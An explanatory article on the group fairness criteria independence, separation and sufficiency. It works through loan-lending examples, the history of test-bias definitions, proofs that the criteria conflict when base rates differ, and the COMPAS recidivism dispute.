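# Independence and separation as group fairness criteria: what they require, why they conflict and when each is appropriate

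## What is compared when a prediction is tested for fairness to groups?

A group fairness criterion compares a model's predictions across social groups, such as races or sexes, and requires some statistical quantity to be equal in all of them. Lenders, employers and courts use such predictions to make decisions about people, and researchers have proposed dozens of criteria for checking them. *Classification*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's (2023) textbook on fairness and machine learning, sorts these criteria into three families. Independence requires predictions to have the same distribution in every group. Separation requires this only among people with the same outcome, such as borrowers who repay. Sufficiency requires people with the same prediction to have the same chance of the outcome, whatever their group.

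All three criteria use the same few variables. A lender knows certain facts about each applicant, such as income and credit history, which are called the features, X. The lender wants to predict the outcome, Y, which is 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if not. A model fitted to past loans turns the features into a score, R, which in the simplest case estimates the probability of repayment. The lender accepts everyone whose score exceeds a chosen threshold, and this yes-or-no result is the decision, Ŷ. The group, A, is the social category across which predictions are compared. A group's base rate is the share of its members with the positive outcome.

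The best threshold depends on how much the lender loses from each kind of mistake. A lender that loses as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan should accept anyone who is more likely than not to repay. If a default costs six times what a repaid loan earns, a ratio that Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan use for illustration, the lender breaks even at a repayment probability of 6/7, or about 86%. Lowering the threshold lets in more people who would repay and more who would default.

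### A loan example

Suppose that 1,000 people from group a and 1,000 from group b apply for loans. In group a 600 would repay, and in group b 300 would, so the base rates are 60% and 30%. In both groups the model accepts 80% of the applicants who would repay and 20% of those who would not. Every applicant then falls into one of four cells:

| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| True positives (accepted, would repay) | 480 | 240 |
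| False negatives (rejected, would repay) | 120 | 60 |
| False positives (accepted, would not repay) | 80 | 140 |
| True negatives (rejected, would not repay) | 320 | 560 |

"Positive" here means repayment or acceptance. Many credit models instead treat default as the positive case, which swaps the meanings of false positives and false negatives and regularly causes confusion.

Three rates summarise the table. Among applicants who would repay, the true positive rate is the share the lender accepts, which is 80% in both groups (480 of 600 in group a and 240 of 300 in group b). Among applicants who would default, the false positive rate is the share the lender accepts, which is 20% in both groups (80 of 400 and 140 of 700). The positive predictive rate, also known as precision, is the share of accepted applicants who repay. It is 86% in group a (480 of 560) and 63% in group b (240 of 380).

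The gap in the predictive rate comes entirely from the base rates. Group b has 700 people who would default and group a has 400, so with the same 20% error rate the lender accepts more bad loans and fewer good ones from group b. Overall accuracy is 80% in both groups, so it can't be used to detect the gap. The decisions satisfy separation because the error rates are the same in both groups, but they violate independence because the lender accepts 560 people from group a and 380 from group b.

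No real lender could fill in the whole table, because rejected applicants never get the chance to repay. The outcomes of the 440 people rejected in group a and the 620 rejected in group b would be unknown. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) discusses this problem, known as selective labels, among the many choices and assumptions that come before any fairness criterion. Someone also has to decide what counts as repayment. In a Federal Reserve dataset on credit scores, the bad outcome includes falling 90 days behind on any one account. The records may also be less complete for some groups. Immigrants who borrowed and repaid informally, outside the banks, can look less reliable than they are. Finally, the table covers only people who applied, so a lender that discouraged members of group b from applying could still pass every test.

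### Why leaving out the group settles nothing

Fairness through unawareness means withholding the group from the model. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, rejected it as ineffective because of redundant encodings, which are other features that can be used to predict the group. Postcode is the standard illustration. In an example from *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025), a bank trains a system on twenty years of loans without recording anyone's skin colour. The system learns that people from one postcode often defaulted. If postcode correlates with racial origin, using this apparently neutral fact leads the bank to treat racial groups differently.

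Many features together can reveal a person's group even if no single feature does so reliably. Suppose that two groups of equal size differ on each of many independent, normally distributed features, but only by a tenth of a standard deviation. One such feature identifies a person's group correctly 52% of the time. Combining 100 of them raises the accuracy to 69%, and combining 1,000 raises it to 94%. Similarly, a visit to one website reveals almost nothing about a person's sex, but a whole browsing history reveals a good deal. Group information is even harder to remove from a genome. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan imagine a start-up that predicts income from DNA. Its predictions could be better than chance, because DNA encodes ancestry and ancestry correlates with income in some countries. Deleting a few genetic markers would not remove the information about ancestry.

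Experiments show that a model can pick up information about group membership without taking the group as an input. Tenev (2024), in *De-Biasing Models of Biased Decisions*, added simulated ethnic bias to real data on mortgage decisions and found that a machine-learning model reproduced the bias without having ethnicity as an input. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, trained models without the group as an input, then tested whether other models could predict the group from the first models' internal representations. They had first removed half the positive cases from the group with the lower base rate, to widen the gap in base rates. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect recovery, the predictions scored 0.63 for Taiwanese credit data, 0.93 for a census dataset on income and 0.98 for chest X-rays. How much group information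 a model encodes therefore varies with the data, and the credit figure is modest.

Gillis (2022), in *The Input Fallacy*, simulated credit pricing on mortgage data from Boston and concluded that excluding race from a model's inputs can even increase disparities. This could happen, for instance, when a lender uses education as a stand-in for ability, an example Gillis gives. If members of a minority are less likely to attend college at any given level of ability, the lender will underrate them. A model that has race as an input can correct for this, but one without it may not.

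Some lenders also remove proxies for the group. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) reports that institutions often keep green, yellow and red lists of variables. But a proxy may be a good reason for a decision. The length of someone's credit history reveals something about their age and also helps predict whether they will repay, so deleting it makes predictions less accurate. Parikh and colleagues argue that a model may encode the group simply because the facts relevant to the prediction differ between groups, and that this alone does not make the model unfair. Whether the group is among the inputs therefore doesn't settle whether a model is fair, so a test has to examine the predictions.

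### Where the criteria come from

Most of these criteria are decades older than research on fairness in machine learning. Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018), in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, trace them to the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, which outlawed discrimination in employment and in federally funded education. Psychologists then had to work out whether the tests that colleges and employers used were discriminatory.

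T. Anne Cleary, who worked at the Educational Testing Service, gave the first quantitative definition of test bias in 1966. Under her definition, a test is biased if a single line, fitted to predict everyone's college grades from their test scores, gives predictions that are consistently too high or too low for members of some group. This definition is closely related to sufficiency. Cleary compared scores on the SAT, the American college admissions test, with grades at three colleges and found little evidence of bias. Larger studies later found that the SAT predicted higher grades for black students than they earned.

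Robert Thorndike objected in 1971 that a test could pass Cleary's check and still produce very different error rates when base rates differ. He proposed instead that each group's acceptances should be proportional to the number of its members who would succeed. The loan example fails this requirement and favours group b. The lender accepts 560 people from group a, where 600 would repay (a ratio of 0.93), and 380 from group b, where 300 would repay (a ratio of 1.27).

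In the same year Richard Darlington restated each of the rival ideas as a rule for how strongly the score may correlate with the group. Here r(AY) is the correlation between group and outcome, and r(RY) is the correlation between score and outcome. The last column of the table uses r(AY) = 0.2, the value in Darlington's graph, and r(RY) = 0.5, which represents a fairly weak test.

| Criterion | Permitted correlation between group and score | Example |
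|---|---|---|
| Cleary's (related to sufficiency) | r(AY) ÷ r(RY) | 0.4 |
| Thorndike's | r(AY) | 0.2 |
| Darlington's third (related to separation) | r(AY) × r(RY) | 0.1 |
| Darlington's fourth (related to independence) | 0 | 0 |

A test that satisfies any one of these rules breaks the other three. The rules also react differently to a poor test. As r(RY) falls, Cleary's permits a stronger link between group and score, while the rule related to separation permits a weaker one. (Correlation is a cruder measure than statistical dependence, and the match with the modern criteria is exact only when the variables are jointly normal.)

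Nancy Cole proposed equal true positive rates in 1973. In 1976, Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick examined the combination of equal true positive and true negative rates, which is separation for yes-or-no decisions. The work then largely stopped, leaving the field with several incompatible definitions and no agreed way to choose among them. Some researchers, including John Hunter and Frank Schmidt, had come to think that each definition reflected different ethical commitments and that statistics could not decide between them. In 2001, Cole called the results "ultimately disappointing".

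Computer scientists began using independence as a constraint on learning algorithms around 2009. Interest in group fairness criteria revived more widely in 2016, with a public dispute over COMPAS, a score for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, and a paper by Hardt and colleagues that defined separation under the name equalised odds. The paper also defined a weaker form, equal opportunity, which equalises only the true positive rate and is the same as Cole's 1973 criterion.

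### What the numbers cannot show

Independence, separation and sufficiency use only the joint distribution of group, prediction and outcome, that is, how often each combination of the three occurs. In the loan example, this means they use only the eight counts in the table. An outsider with the right data can therefore check a lender's model without seeing how it works, which matters because many scoring formulas are trade secrets. But the counts contain no information about causes. Two lenders might show the same gap in acceptance rates, one because its staff are hostile to group b and the other because members of group b earn less for reasons outside the lender's control.

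Hardt and colleagues proved that this limit is unavoidable by constructing two imaginary worlds. Each world has two groups of equal size, coded A = +1 and A = −1. The outcome is also coded +1 or −1, where +1 means repayment.

In the profiling world, 88% of one group repay and 12% of the other. The lender sees a financial record, X₂, which equals the outcome plus standard normal noise and is linked to the group only through the outcome. The most accurate score, R = A + X₂, adds the group, A, to the record. Two applicants with identical records therefore get different scores if they differ in group, or in some stand-in for it, such as the language they speak at home.

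In a hypothetical world, repayment depends only on an applicant's wealth, X₃, and one group is richer. The most accurate score is wealth itself, R = X₃, so two equally wealthy applicants always get the same score.

Most people would judge these lenders differently, but their statistics can match exactly. In the profiling world, the group contributes 2A to the log-odds of repayment and the record contributes 2X₂, for a total of 2R. The chance of repayment at score R is therefore 1/(1 + e^(−2R)), whatever the applicant's group. The wealth world is constructed so that wealth has the same effect on repayment, and X₃ has the same distribution within each group that A + X₂ has in the profiling world. Group, score and outcome then have the same joint distribution in both worlds, so the lenders must either both pass or both fail any criterion that uses only those three. Adding the features to the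 data does not help by itself, because a dataset in which X₃ = A + X₂ could come from either world. Telling the worlds apart requires knowing what the features mean and what causes what.

Anne Anastasi wrote in 1961 that no test score can "reveal the origin of the behavior it reflects". The same problem still arises in lending. A gap in credit scores between racial groups may reflect real differences in finances that past discrimination produced, or may arise because the scores have traditionally included mortgage payments and left out rent. Gillis doubts that the data can always separate these two explanations.

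## What exactly do independence and separation require?

Independence requires a model's predictions to have the same distribution in every group. If a tenth of one group scores above 700, then a tenth of every other group must do so too, and the same must hold at every other cut-off. In symbols the condition is R ⊥ A, where ⊥ means "is statistically independent of". Knowing someone's score would then give no clue to their group. A yes-or-no decision has only one rate that can differ between groups, so independence reduces to equal acceptance rates. For every pair of groups a and b:

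P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

The left-hand side is the probability that a member of group a is accepted. Because the condition does not involve the outcome, Y, an auditor can check whether the condition holds without knowing who would have repaid.

Separation applies the same requirement within each outcome. Among people who would repay, scores must have the same distribution in every group, and likewise among people who would default. In symbols this is R ⊥ A | Y, where the bar means "given". Scores may still differ between groups overall, but only as far as the groups differ in their outcomes. For a yes-or-no decision, separation means equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates:

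P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = b)

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = b)

The loan decisions satisfy separation exactly because, in both groups, the lender accepts 80% of applicants who would repay and 20% of those who would not. A group's overall acceptance rate is the average of these two rates, weighted by the shares of its applicants who would and would not repay. For group a this is 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 20% = 56%, and for group b it is 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 20% = 38%. The overall rates differ by 18 percentage points, so the decisions violate independence.

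The same numbers show what each condition means in terms of information. Half of all applicants come from group a, but 60% of accepted applicants do (560 of 940), so knowing the decision helps us guess an applicant's group. Of the 900 people who would repay, two thirds come from group a, as do two thirds of those the lender accepts (480 of 720) and two thirds of those it rejects (120 of 180). Once we know that someone would repay, also knowing the decision doesn't help us guess their group.

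### Other names for the criteria

Researchers have given each criterion several names, which makes the literature look more varied than it is. The table combines the lists of names in *Classification*, *Fairness Definitions Explained* (Verma and Rubin, 2018) and *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020).

| Criterion | What must be equal across groups | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Acceptance rates | Demographic parity, statistical parity, group fairness, equal acceptance rate, benchmarking |
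| Separation | True and false positive rates | Equalised odds, conditional procedure accuracy equality, avoiding disparate mistreatment |
| Equal opportunity | True positive rates only | False negative error rate balance |
| Predictive equality | False positive rates only | False positive error rate balance |
| Conditional independence on chosen features | Acceptance rates among people alike in those features | Conditional statistical parity, conditional group fairness |

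"Group fairness" is a confusing name for independence, because many people use it for the whole family of criteria.

### Looser versions

Two real groups will rarely have exactly equal rates, so researchers have proposed weaker forms of each condition. The simplest allows a gap of at most ε, a small number that someone has to choose. The loan decisions satisfy this form of independence only if ε is at least 0.18. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) extended the idea to decisions with more than two possible results, such as which of several credit cards to advertise to a customer. Under their definition, the chance of being shown a card from any given set may differ between groups by at most ε.

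An alternative is to require that the lower acceptance rate divided by the higher be at least 1 − ε. Setting ε to 0.2 gives a condition like the four-fifths rule in American employment law. The lender fails this test because its ratio is 38 ÷ 56, or 0.68. To pass, it would have to accept 448 people from group b instead of 380.

Differences and ratios can lead to opposite conclusions. A firm that accepts 2% of one group and 1% of another has a gap of only one point, but a ratio of 0.5. A firm that accepts 98% and 80% has the same 18-point gap as the lender, yet its ratio of 0.82 would pass at ε = 0.2, even though it rejects one group at ten times the rate of the other.

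A third version limits the mutual information between group and score, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. It is defined as I(A; R) = H(A) + H(R) − H(A, R), where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. Mutual information is zero exactly when independence holds, and it works as well for a score with hundreds of values as for a yes-or-no decision. But a tolerable amount is hard to choose. The loan decisions carry 0.024 bits about the applicant's group, out of a possible 1 bit, which sounds negligible even though the gap is 18 points. The figure is so small because mutual information shrinks roughly with the square of the gap, so a 9-point gap would give only about 0.006 bits.

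One can loosen separation in the same ways, by allowing some slack in each error rate. Equal opportunity instead drops one of the two equations, so people who would repay must have the same chance of a loan in every group, but the criterion does not limit how the lender treats people who would default. Hardt and colleagues argued for it when one outcome is the "advantaged" one, such as repaying a loan or deserving a promotion. A false negative then means that someone lost an opportunity they would have used well.

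A model can satisfy equal opportunity but violate separation, as Verma and Rubin's results show. They trained a standard logistic regression model on data about 1,000 German loan applicants to predict whether each had a good or bad credit rating, and compared married or divorced men with married or divorced women. Among applicants with good credit, the model correctly rated 86% of both sexes as good, so it satisfied equal opportunity. Among applicants with bad credit, it wrongly rated 70% of the men and 55% of the women as good, so it violated separation. It also violated independence, since it rated 81% of the men and 75% of the women as good overall.

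Which error rate matters depends on how one codes the decision. In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) studied whether courts should detain defendants before trial, and coded detention as the positive decision. Their criterion of predictive equality requires equal false positive rates, so defendants who would not commit a violent crime must be detained at the same rate whatever their race. If we code release as the positive decision instead, this requirement is the same as equal opportunity.

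### What each criterion fails to detect

Independence can hold even when a firm selects carefully in one group and carelessly in another. *Classification* describes such a firm. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for jobs, and 500 in each group would do the work well. The firm hires 300 from each group. It interviews applicants from group a thoroughly, and 270 of those it hires do well, but it picks from group b at random, and only 150 of those it hires do well.

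The firm hires 30% of each group, so independence holds. But a good applicant has a 54% chance of a job in group a and a 30% chance in group b. In the firm's records, 90% of hires from group a will have succeeded but only 50% of those from group b, although the two groups were equally able. Someone could later use those records to justify hiring fewer people from group b.

Dwork and colleagues considered an employer who does this on purpose, and called it a self-fulfilling prophecy. They also mentioned reports of firms whose auditors check that enough minority candidates get interviews, but take less care over whether the best ones do. The problem can also arise without ill will. A firm that has mostly hired from group a will know more about how to judge its members, and a model trained on the firm's data may make fewer errors for them. All these cases would violate separation, because the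 error rates differ between groups.

Both criteria can also miss unequal treatment within a group. Suppose a lender has equal numbers of black men, black women, white men and white women as applicants, all equally likely to repay. If it accepts every black man and every white woman, and nobody else, it accepts half of each race and half of each sex. It satisfies both criteria for race and for sex, yet rejects every black woman. Treating each combination of race and sex as its own group would reveal this. It would not reveal the problem in the case that Verma and Rubin describe, in which a lender accepts equal shares of men and women but picks the men at random and the women by their savings.

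Separation allows any gap in acceptance rates that matches a gap in outcomes. A perfect predictor accepts everyone who would repay and nobody else, so its true positive rate is 100% and its false positive rate 0% in every group. In the loan example, it would accept 60% of group a and 30% of group b, a gap of 30 points, which is wider than the imperfect model's 18.

Hardt and colleagues counted this as an advantage. They thought a perfect predictor could hardly be discriminatory, since its predictions always match what happens, and they criticised independence for ruling it out. Their argument assumes that the outcome is a fair basis for the decision. If members of group b would default more often because employers underpay them, a perfect predictor passes that disadvantage on in full and still satisfies separation.

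Neither independence nor separation requires accurate predictions. A lender that approved applicants by lottery would satisfy both, because every applicant would have the same chance of approval, regardless of their group or whether they would repay.

### Independence among people alike in chosen features

Between these two criteria lies a form of independence that compares only people who are alike in some chosen features, W, such as education or income. For every value w of those features, and every pair of groups:

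P(Ŷ = 1 | W = w, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | W = w, A = b)

In *On conditional parity as a notion of non-discrimination in machine learning*, Ritov, Sun and Zhao (2017) treated conditional parity as the general pattern behind many fairness criteria. Conditioning on the outcome gives separation, and conditioning on nothing gives independence.

The argument for the conditional form is that some gaps have innocent explanations. In *Handling Conditional Discrimination*, Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders (2011) imagined a university with 1,000 male and 1,000 female applicants. Medicine accepts 20% of applicants of each sex, and computer science accepts 40%. But 800 of the women apply to medicine and 800 of the men to computer science, so the university accepts 36% of men and only 24% of women. Independence fails, but conditional independence on the programme holds. Similarly, the University of California,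 Berkeley, admitted 44% of male graduate applicants and 35% of female ones in 1973, but a comparison within departments showed a small bias in favour of women, who had tended to apply to the more selective departments.

An innocent explanation may account for only part of a gap. In a second version of the example, medicine accepts 25% of men and 15% of women, and computer science accepts 45% and 35%. The overall rates are 41% for men and 19% for women, a gap of 22 points. To separate the explained part of the gap from discrimination, Žliobaitė and colleagues estimated the rate at which each programme would have accepted both sexes if it had treated them equally. They used the midpoint of each programme's male and female rates, which gives 20% and 40% again. Differences in where people applied would then explain 12 points, leaving 10 points as discrimination.

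The answer depends on that choice of midpoint. If we instead used each programme's overall acceptance rate (17% for medicine and 43% for computer science), differences in applications would explain 15.6 points and leave only 6.4. But medicine's overall rate is low partly because it discriminates against women, who make up most of its applicants. Using that rate would therefore attribute some of the discrimination to differences in applications.

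### How the choice of features can hide discrimination

Conditioning on more features makes the test easier to pass. If W contains every feature the model uses, and group is not one of them, two people with the same features always get the same prediction, so the model passes however it uses those features. A lender that used postcode as a stand-in for race would pass a test that compared only people with the same postcode.

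*Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) gives two examples from American history of how controlling for a variable can hide discrimination. In 1955 the Duke Power Company began to require a high school diploma for promotion, which excluded most of its black employees. The Supreme Court ruled in 1971 that the requirement was unlawful because it had little to do with job performance. A test that compared only employees with the same education would have missed much of the disparity, because the diploma was the means of exclusion. Lenders also once refused mortgages in minority neighbourhoods, a practice known as redlining. A test that compared only applicants within the same neighbourhood would find no racial discrimination.

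Leaving out a relevant feature can make a test report discrimination where there is none. This may happen if loan officers rely on payment history, payment history differs between racial groups, and the test omits it. Postcode is hard to classify because it reveals race but may also carry relevant information, such as local property prices.

Jung and colleagues proposed conditioning on a single quantity, the estimated risk of the outcome, and using the other features only to estimate it. They applied this to 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York between 2008 and 2011. Police searched black and Hispanic people for weapons more often than white people with the same estimated chance of carrying one. The disparity was substantially larger than in a standard analysis that controlled for every recorded feature. This method doesn't require defending each feature separately, but its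 results can still be wrong if officers saw something relevant that the data left out.

Otherwise, somebody must decide which features are legitimate. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) counts a feature as legitimate if ethics or law can justify it, and Žliobaitė and colleagues leave the choice to lawmakers or experts in the field. They suggest that working hours might justify a difference in pay between men and women, but that being a husband or a wife could not, because it is nearly the same as being a man or a woman. Even the university's choice of programme as a legitimate feature is open to dispute. If the university had kept medicine small because women preferred it, comparing applicants within programmes would hide that decision.

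The conditional form also does not necessarily narrow the overall gap between groups. A lender could accept both groups at the same rate at every income level and still accept far fewer people from the poorer group.

### From scores to decisions and back

If a score satisfies independence, the same share of every group lies above any given threshold, so a lender that applies one threshold to everyone will accept equal shares of each group. Different thresholds for different groups can undo this. If the threshold is 600 for group a and 650 for group b, the lender will usually accept a smaller share of group b. Similarly, if a score satisfies separation, decisions based on a single threshold do too. Among people who would repay, the lender accepts the same share of every group, and the same holds among people who would default.

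The reverse does not hold, because equal rates at one threshold say little about the rest of the score. Suppose that the loan model gives only three scores, distributed as follows:

| Score | Would repay, group a | Would repay, group b | Would default, both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 50% | 20% | 0% |
| 60 | 30% | 60% | 20% |
| 40 | 20% | 20% | 80% |

With a threshold of 50, the lender accepts 80% of the people who would repay and 20% of those who would default in both groups, as before. The decisions therefore satisfy separation even though the score does not. If the lender raised the threshold to 70, it would accept half of the people in group a who would repay but only a fifth of those in group b, a disparity that an audit at the old threshold would not have revealed.

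Testing the score itself requires comparing error rates at every threshold. Plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves gives a ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve. Hardt and colleagues showed that a score satisfies separation only if, at each threshold, every group is at the same point on this plot, so curves of the same shape are not enough.

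Their profiling world shows why. There the lender's score is R = A + X₂, where A is the group, coded +1 or −1, and X₂ is a financial record. The two groups have identical ROC curves, because adding a constant to everyone's score in a group doesn't change how well the score ranks its members. But a common threshold of zero puts the groups at different points on the curve. In the favoured group, the lender accepts 98% of the people who would repay and 50% of those who would default. In the other group, it accepts 50% and 2%. Thresholds of +1 for the favoured group and −1 for the other would equalise the error rates, and the lender would then accept 84% of the people who would repay and 16% of those who would default in each group.

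## Can independence and separation both hold?

For a yes-or-no outcome, a model can satisfy both independence and separation only if the groups have equal base rates or the predictions carry no information about the outcome. *Classification* proves this using the law of total probability, by which a group's overall rate is the weighted average of the rates for its parts.

Take any score r, or simply the decision to accept. Let r₁ be the probability that someone who would repay gets this score, and r₀ the probability that someone who would default gets it. If separation holds, r₁ and r₀ are the same in every group. The share of group a that gets the score then depends only on the group's base rate, p_a:

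P(R = r | A = a) = p_a r₁ + (1 − p_a) r₀

Among all applicants together, who have an overall base rate of p, the share is:

P(R = r) = p r₁ + (1 − p) r₀

If independence also holds, these two shares are equal. Subtracting one from the other gives:

(p − p_a)(r₁ − r₀) = 0

One of the two factors must therefore be zero. If the base rates differ, p_a differs from p in at least one group, so r₁ must equal r₀. This holds for every score r, so people who would repay and people who would default get each score equally often, and the score is useless for predicting who will repay.

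If separation holds, the gap in acceptance rates between two groups equals the gap in their base rates multiplied by the difference between the true and false positive rates. In the loan example, this is 0.3 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.18, so the lender violates independence by 18 percentage points.

### Outcomes with more than two values

The proof fails if the outcome can take three values. Suppose that borrowers repay nothing, half or all of a loan (Y = 0, 1 or 2), and that the lender's chance of accepting someone depends only on which of these they would do:

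| Outcome | Share of group a | Share of group b | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (repays nothing) | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 (repays half) | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 2 (repays all) | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |

Separation holds because an applicant's chance of acceptance depends only on the outcome, not on the group. The lender accepts ½ × ½ + ¼ × 1 = ½ of group a and ½ × 1 = ½ of group b, so independence holds too. Yet the groups differ in their outcomes, and the decisions are informative because the lender accepts everyone who would repay in full and nobody who would repay nothing.

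With only two outcomes, a group that has more people who repay must have equally fewer who default, and an informative decision will accept more of its members. With three, group a can have more people in the middle and fewer at both ends, and the effects on its acceptance rate can cancel. The empty cell in the table isn't essential, because shares of 3/8, 1/4 and 3/8 in group b would work as well. But the cancellation has to be exact. If group b's shares were 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, the lender would accept only 3/8 of its members. Real data would rarely balance so neatly for a model that nobody had adjusted to make it happen. (House prices take far more than three values, so the conflict needs separate treatment there.)

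### Sufficiency and calibration by group

Separation compares the predictions of people who have the same outcome. Sufficiency compares the outcomes of people who have the same prediction. In symbols it is Y ⊥ A | R, and for a yes-or-no outcome it means that for every score r and every pair of groups:

P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = b)

If a score satisfies sufficiency, a lender who knows an applicant's score learns nothing more about their chance of repaying from their group. Calibration by group also requires the repayment rate at each score to equal the score itself, so that in every group 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 repay. Any score that satisfies sufficiency can be calibrated by group by replacing each value with the repayment rate at that value.

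When decisions are yes or no, sufficiency requires repayment rates to be equal across groups among accepted applicants and also among rejected ones. The loan decisions meet neither requirement. Among accepted applicants, 86% of group a and 63% of group b would repay. Among rejected applicants, 27% of group a (120 of 440) and 10% of group b (60 of 620) would have repaid.

Calibration by group is a fairly weak guarantee, because scores can satisfy it without distinguishing between members of the same group. For example, if the base rates are 0.6 in group a and 0.3 in group b, a lender could give everyone in each group their group's base rate as a score, and the scores would be calibrated.

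Independence and sufficiency cannot both hold when base rates differ. Sufficiency means that the share of people with score r who repay, f(r), is the same in every group. A group's base rate is the average of f(r) over its members' scores. Independence gives every group the same distribution of scores, so their base rates must be equal. For instance, if a lender accepted half of each group, and in both groups 80% of those accepted and 20% of those rejected would repay, both would have a base rate of 50%. Even a perfect predictor violates independence when base rates differ. The argument also works for outcomes with more than two values if it is applied to the share of people with each value.

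**Separation and sufficiency** can both hold if the predictions are perfect, but otherwise they conflict too. For decisions, this follows from Bayes' rule. Write TPR and FPR for the true and false positive rates, and PPV (positive predictive value) for the share of accepted applicants who repay. Then in each group:

PPV ÷ (1 − PPV) = (TPR ÷ FPR) × (p ÷ (1 − p))

The last factor is the odds that an applicant repays, which are 6 to 4 in group a and 3 to 7 in group b. Separation makes TPR ÷ FPR the same in both groups, and in the loan example it is 4. Multiplying both groups' odds by 4 leaves them unequal, at 6 to 1 for accepted applicants in group a and about 1.7 to 1 for those in group b, which correspond to the 86% and 63% above.

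The formula does not apply to a lender that never accepts anyone who would default. Everyone it accepts repays, so the predictive values are equal across groups even if the lender rejects many applicants who would have repaid. But those applicants make up a larger share of the rejected in the group with the higher base rate, so sufficiency still fails unless the lender accepts everyone who would repay.

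For scores, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved the conflict using less than full separation. They required only that people who would repay have the same average score in every group, and likewise people who would default. They called these conditions balance for the positive class and balance for the negative class. Call the two averages y and x. If a score is calibrated, the average score in a group equals its base rate, so in each group:

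p y + (1 − p) x = p

In the loan example, this gives 0.6y + 0.4x = 0.6 for group a and 0.3y + 0.7x = 0.3 for group b. The only solution is y = 1 and x = 0. Since scores must be between 0 and 1, everyone who would repay must score exactly 1 and everyone who would default must score exactly 0. The proof doesn't depend on how the scores were produced, so it applies to a judge's estimates as well as a computer's.

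*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) extended this argument from calibration to sufficiency by applying it to f(R) instead of the score. *Classification* gives a version for outcomes with any number of values, which assumes that every combination of group, score and outcome sometimes occurs. The three-valued example violates sufficiency because half of the accepted borrowers in group a repay in full, compared with all of those in group b.

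### Why accurate models tend to violate separation

A model trained only for accuracy often comes close to satisfying sufficiency. The most accurate possible score gives each person the average outcome among people with the same features. Suppose a model gives some members of group b a score of 0.6, but only 40% of them repay. If the features identify these people, lowering their scores reduces the model's error, so training tends to remove such gaps.

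Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan tested this on census data from California, Texas and Florida. They trained a random forest to predict income, without a fairness constraint. Its scores were close to calibrated for the three largest racial groups and for both sexes. They add that calibration by group generally fails when the group can't be inferred from the model's inputs. This is another reason to doubt that hiding the group makes a model fair.

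Because accurate scores tend to satisfy sufficiency, they tend to violate separation whenever base rates differ. The violation can be large. Suppose that a calibrated score has only two values, 80% and 20%. To produce base rates of 60% and 30%, two thirds of group a and one sixth of group b must have the higher score. A lender that accepts everyone with a score of 80% gets these results:

| | Group a | Group b |
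|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 67% | 17% |
| Accepted, among those who would repay | 89% | 44% |
| Accepted, among those who would default | 33% | 5% |

The lender applies one threshold to everyone, and a score means the same thing in both groups. Yet a good applicant from group b is half as likely to get a loan as a good applicant from group a. The gap in acceptance rates is 50 percentage points, much wider than the 30-point gap in base rates, so the lender is further from independence than under the original loan model.

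### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS, a tool made by Northpointe, scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published an analysis of COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida, which used them mainly to decide whether to release defendants before trial. As ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains, the reporters matched scores from 2013 and 2014 to court and jail records, and counted someone as reoffending if they were booked into jail for a new offence within two years. They treated every score above 4, which COMPAS labels medium or high, as a prediction of reoffending.

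Reoffending is the positive outcome here, so a false positive is a defendant whom COMPAS flagged but who did not reoffend. ProPublica's counts give the following rates:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of defendants | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Flagged as medium or high risk | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
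| Reoffended, among those flagged | 63% | 59% |
| Reoffended, among those not flagged | 35% | 29% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against black defendants because, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been flagged. Northpointe replied that flagged defendants of both races reoffended at similar rates, and other researchers found that the scores were calibrated. ProPublica was in effect testing separation, while its critics were testing sufficiency or parts of it. The scores also violated independence, since flag rates for the two groups differed by 24 percentage points, but neither side emphasized this.

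Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two findings were connected. With FNR for the false negative rate, every yes-or-no prediction obeys this equation in each group:

FPR = (p ÷ (1 − p)) × ((1 − PPV) ÷ PPV) × (1 − FNR)

For black defendants the three factors are 1.06, 0.59 and 0.72, and their product is the 45% in the table. For white defendants they are 0.65, 0.69 and 0.52, and their product is 23%. If two groups have the same PPV but different base rates, they must differ in at least one of the error rates, unless there are no false positives.

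The equation also shows roughly how much of the disparity the base rates account for. If COMPAS's PPV had been 61% and its false negative rate 37% for both races, as they were for all defendants together, its false positive rate would still have been about 42% for black defendants and 26% for white defendants. Northpointe could therefore have closed most of this gap only by giving up equal predictive values or by accepting a wider gap in false negatives.

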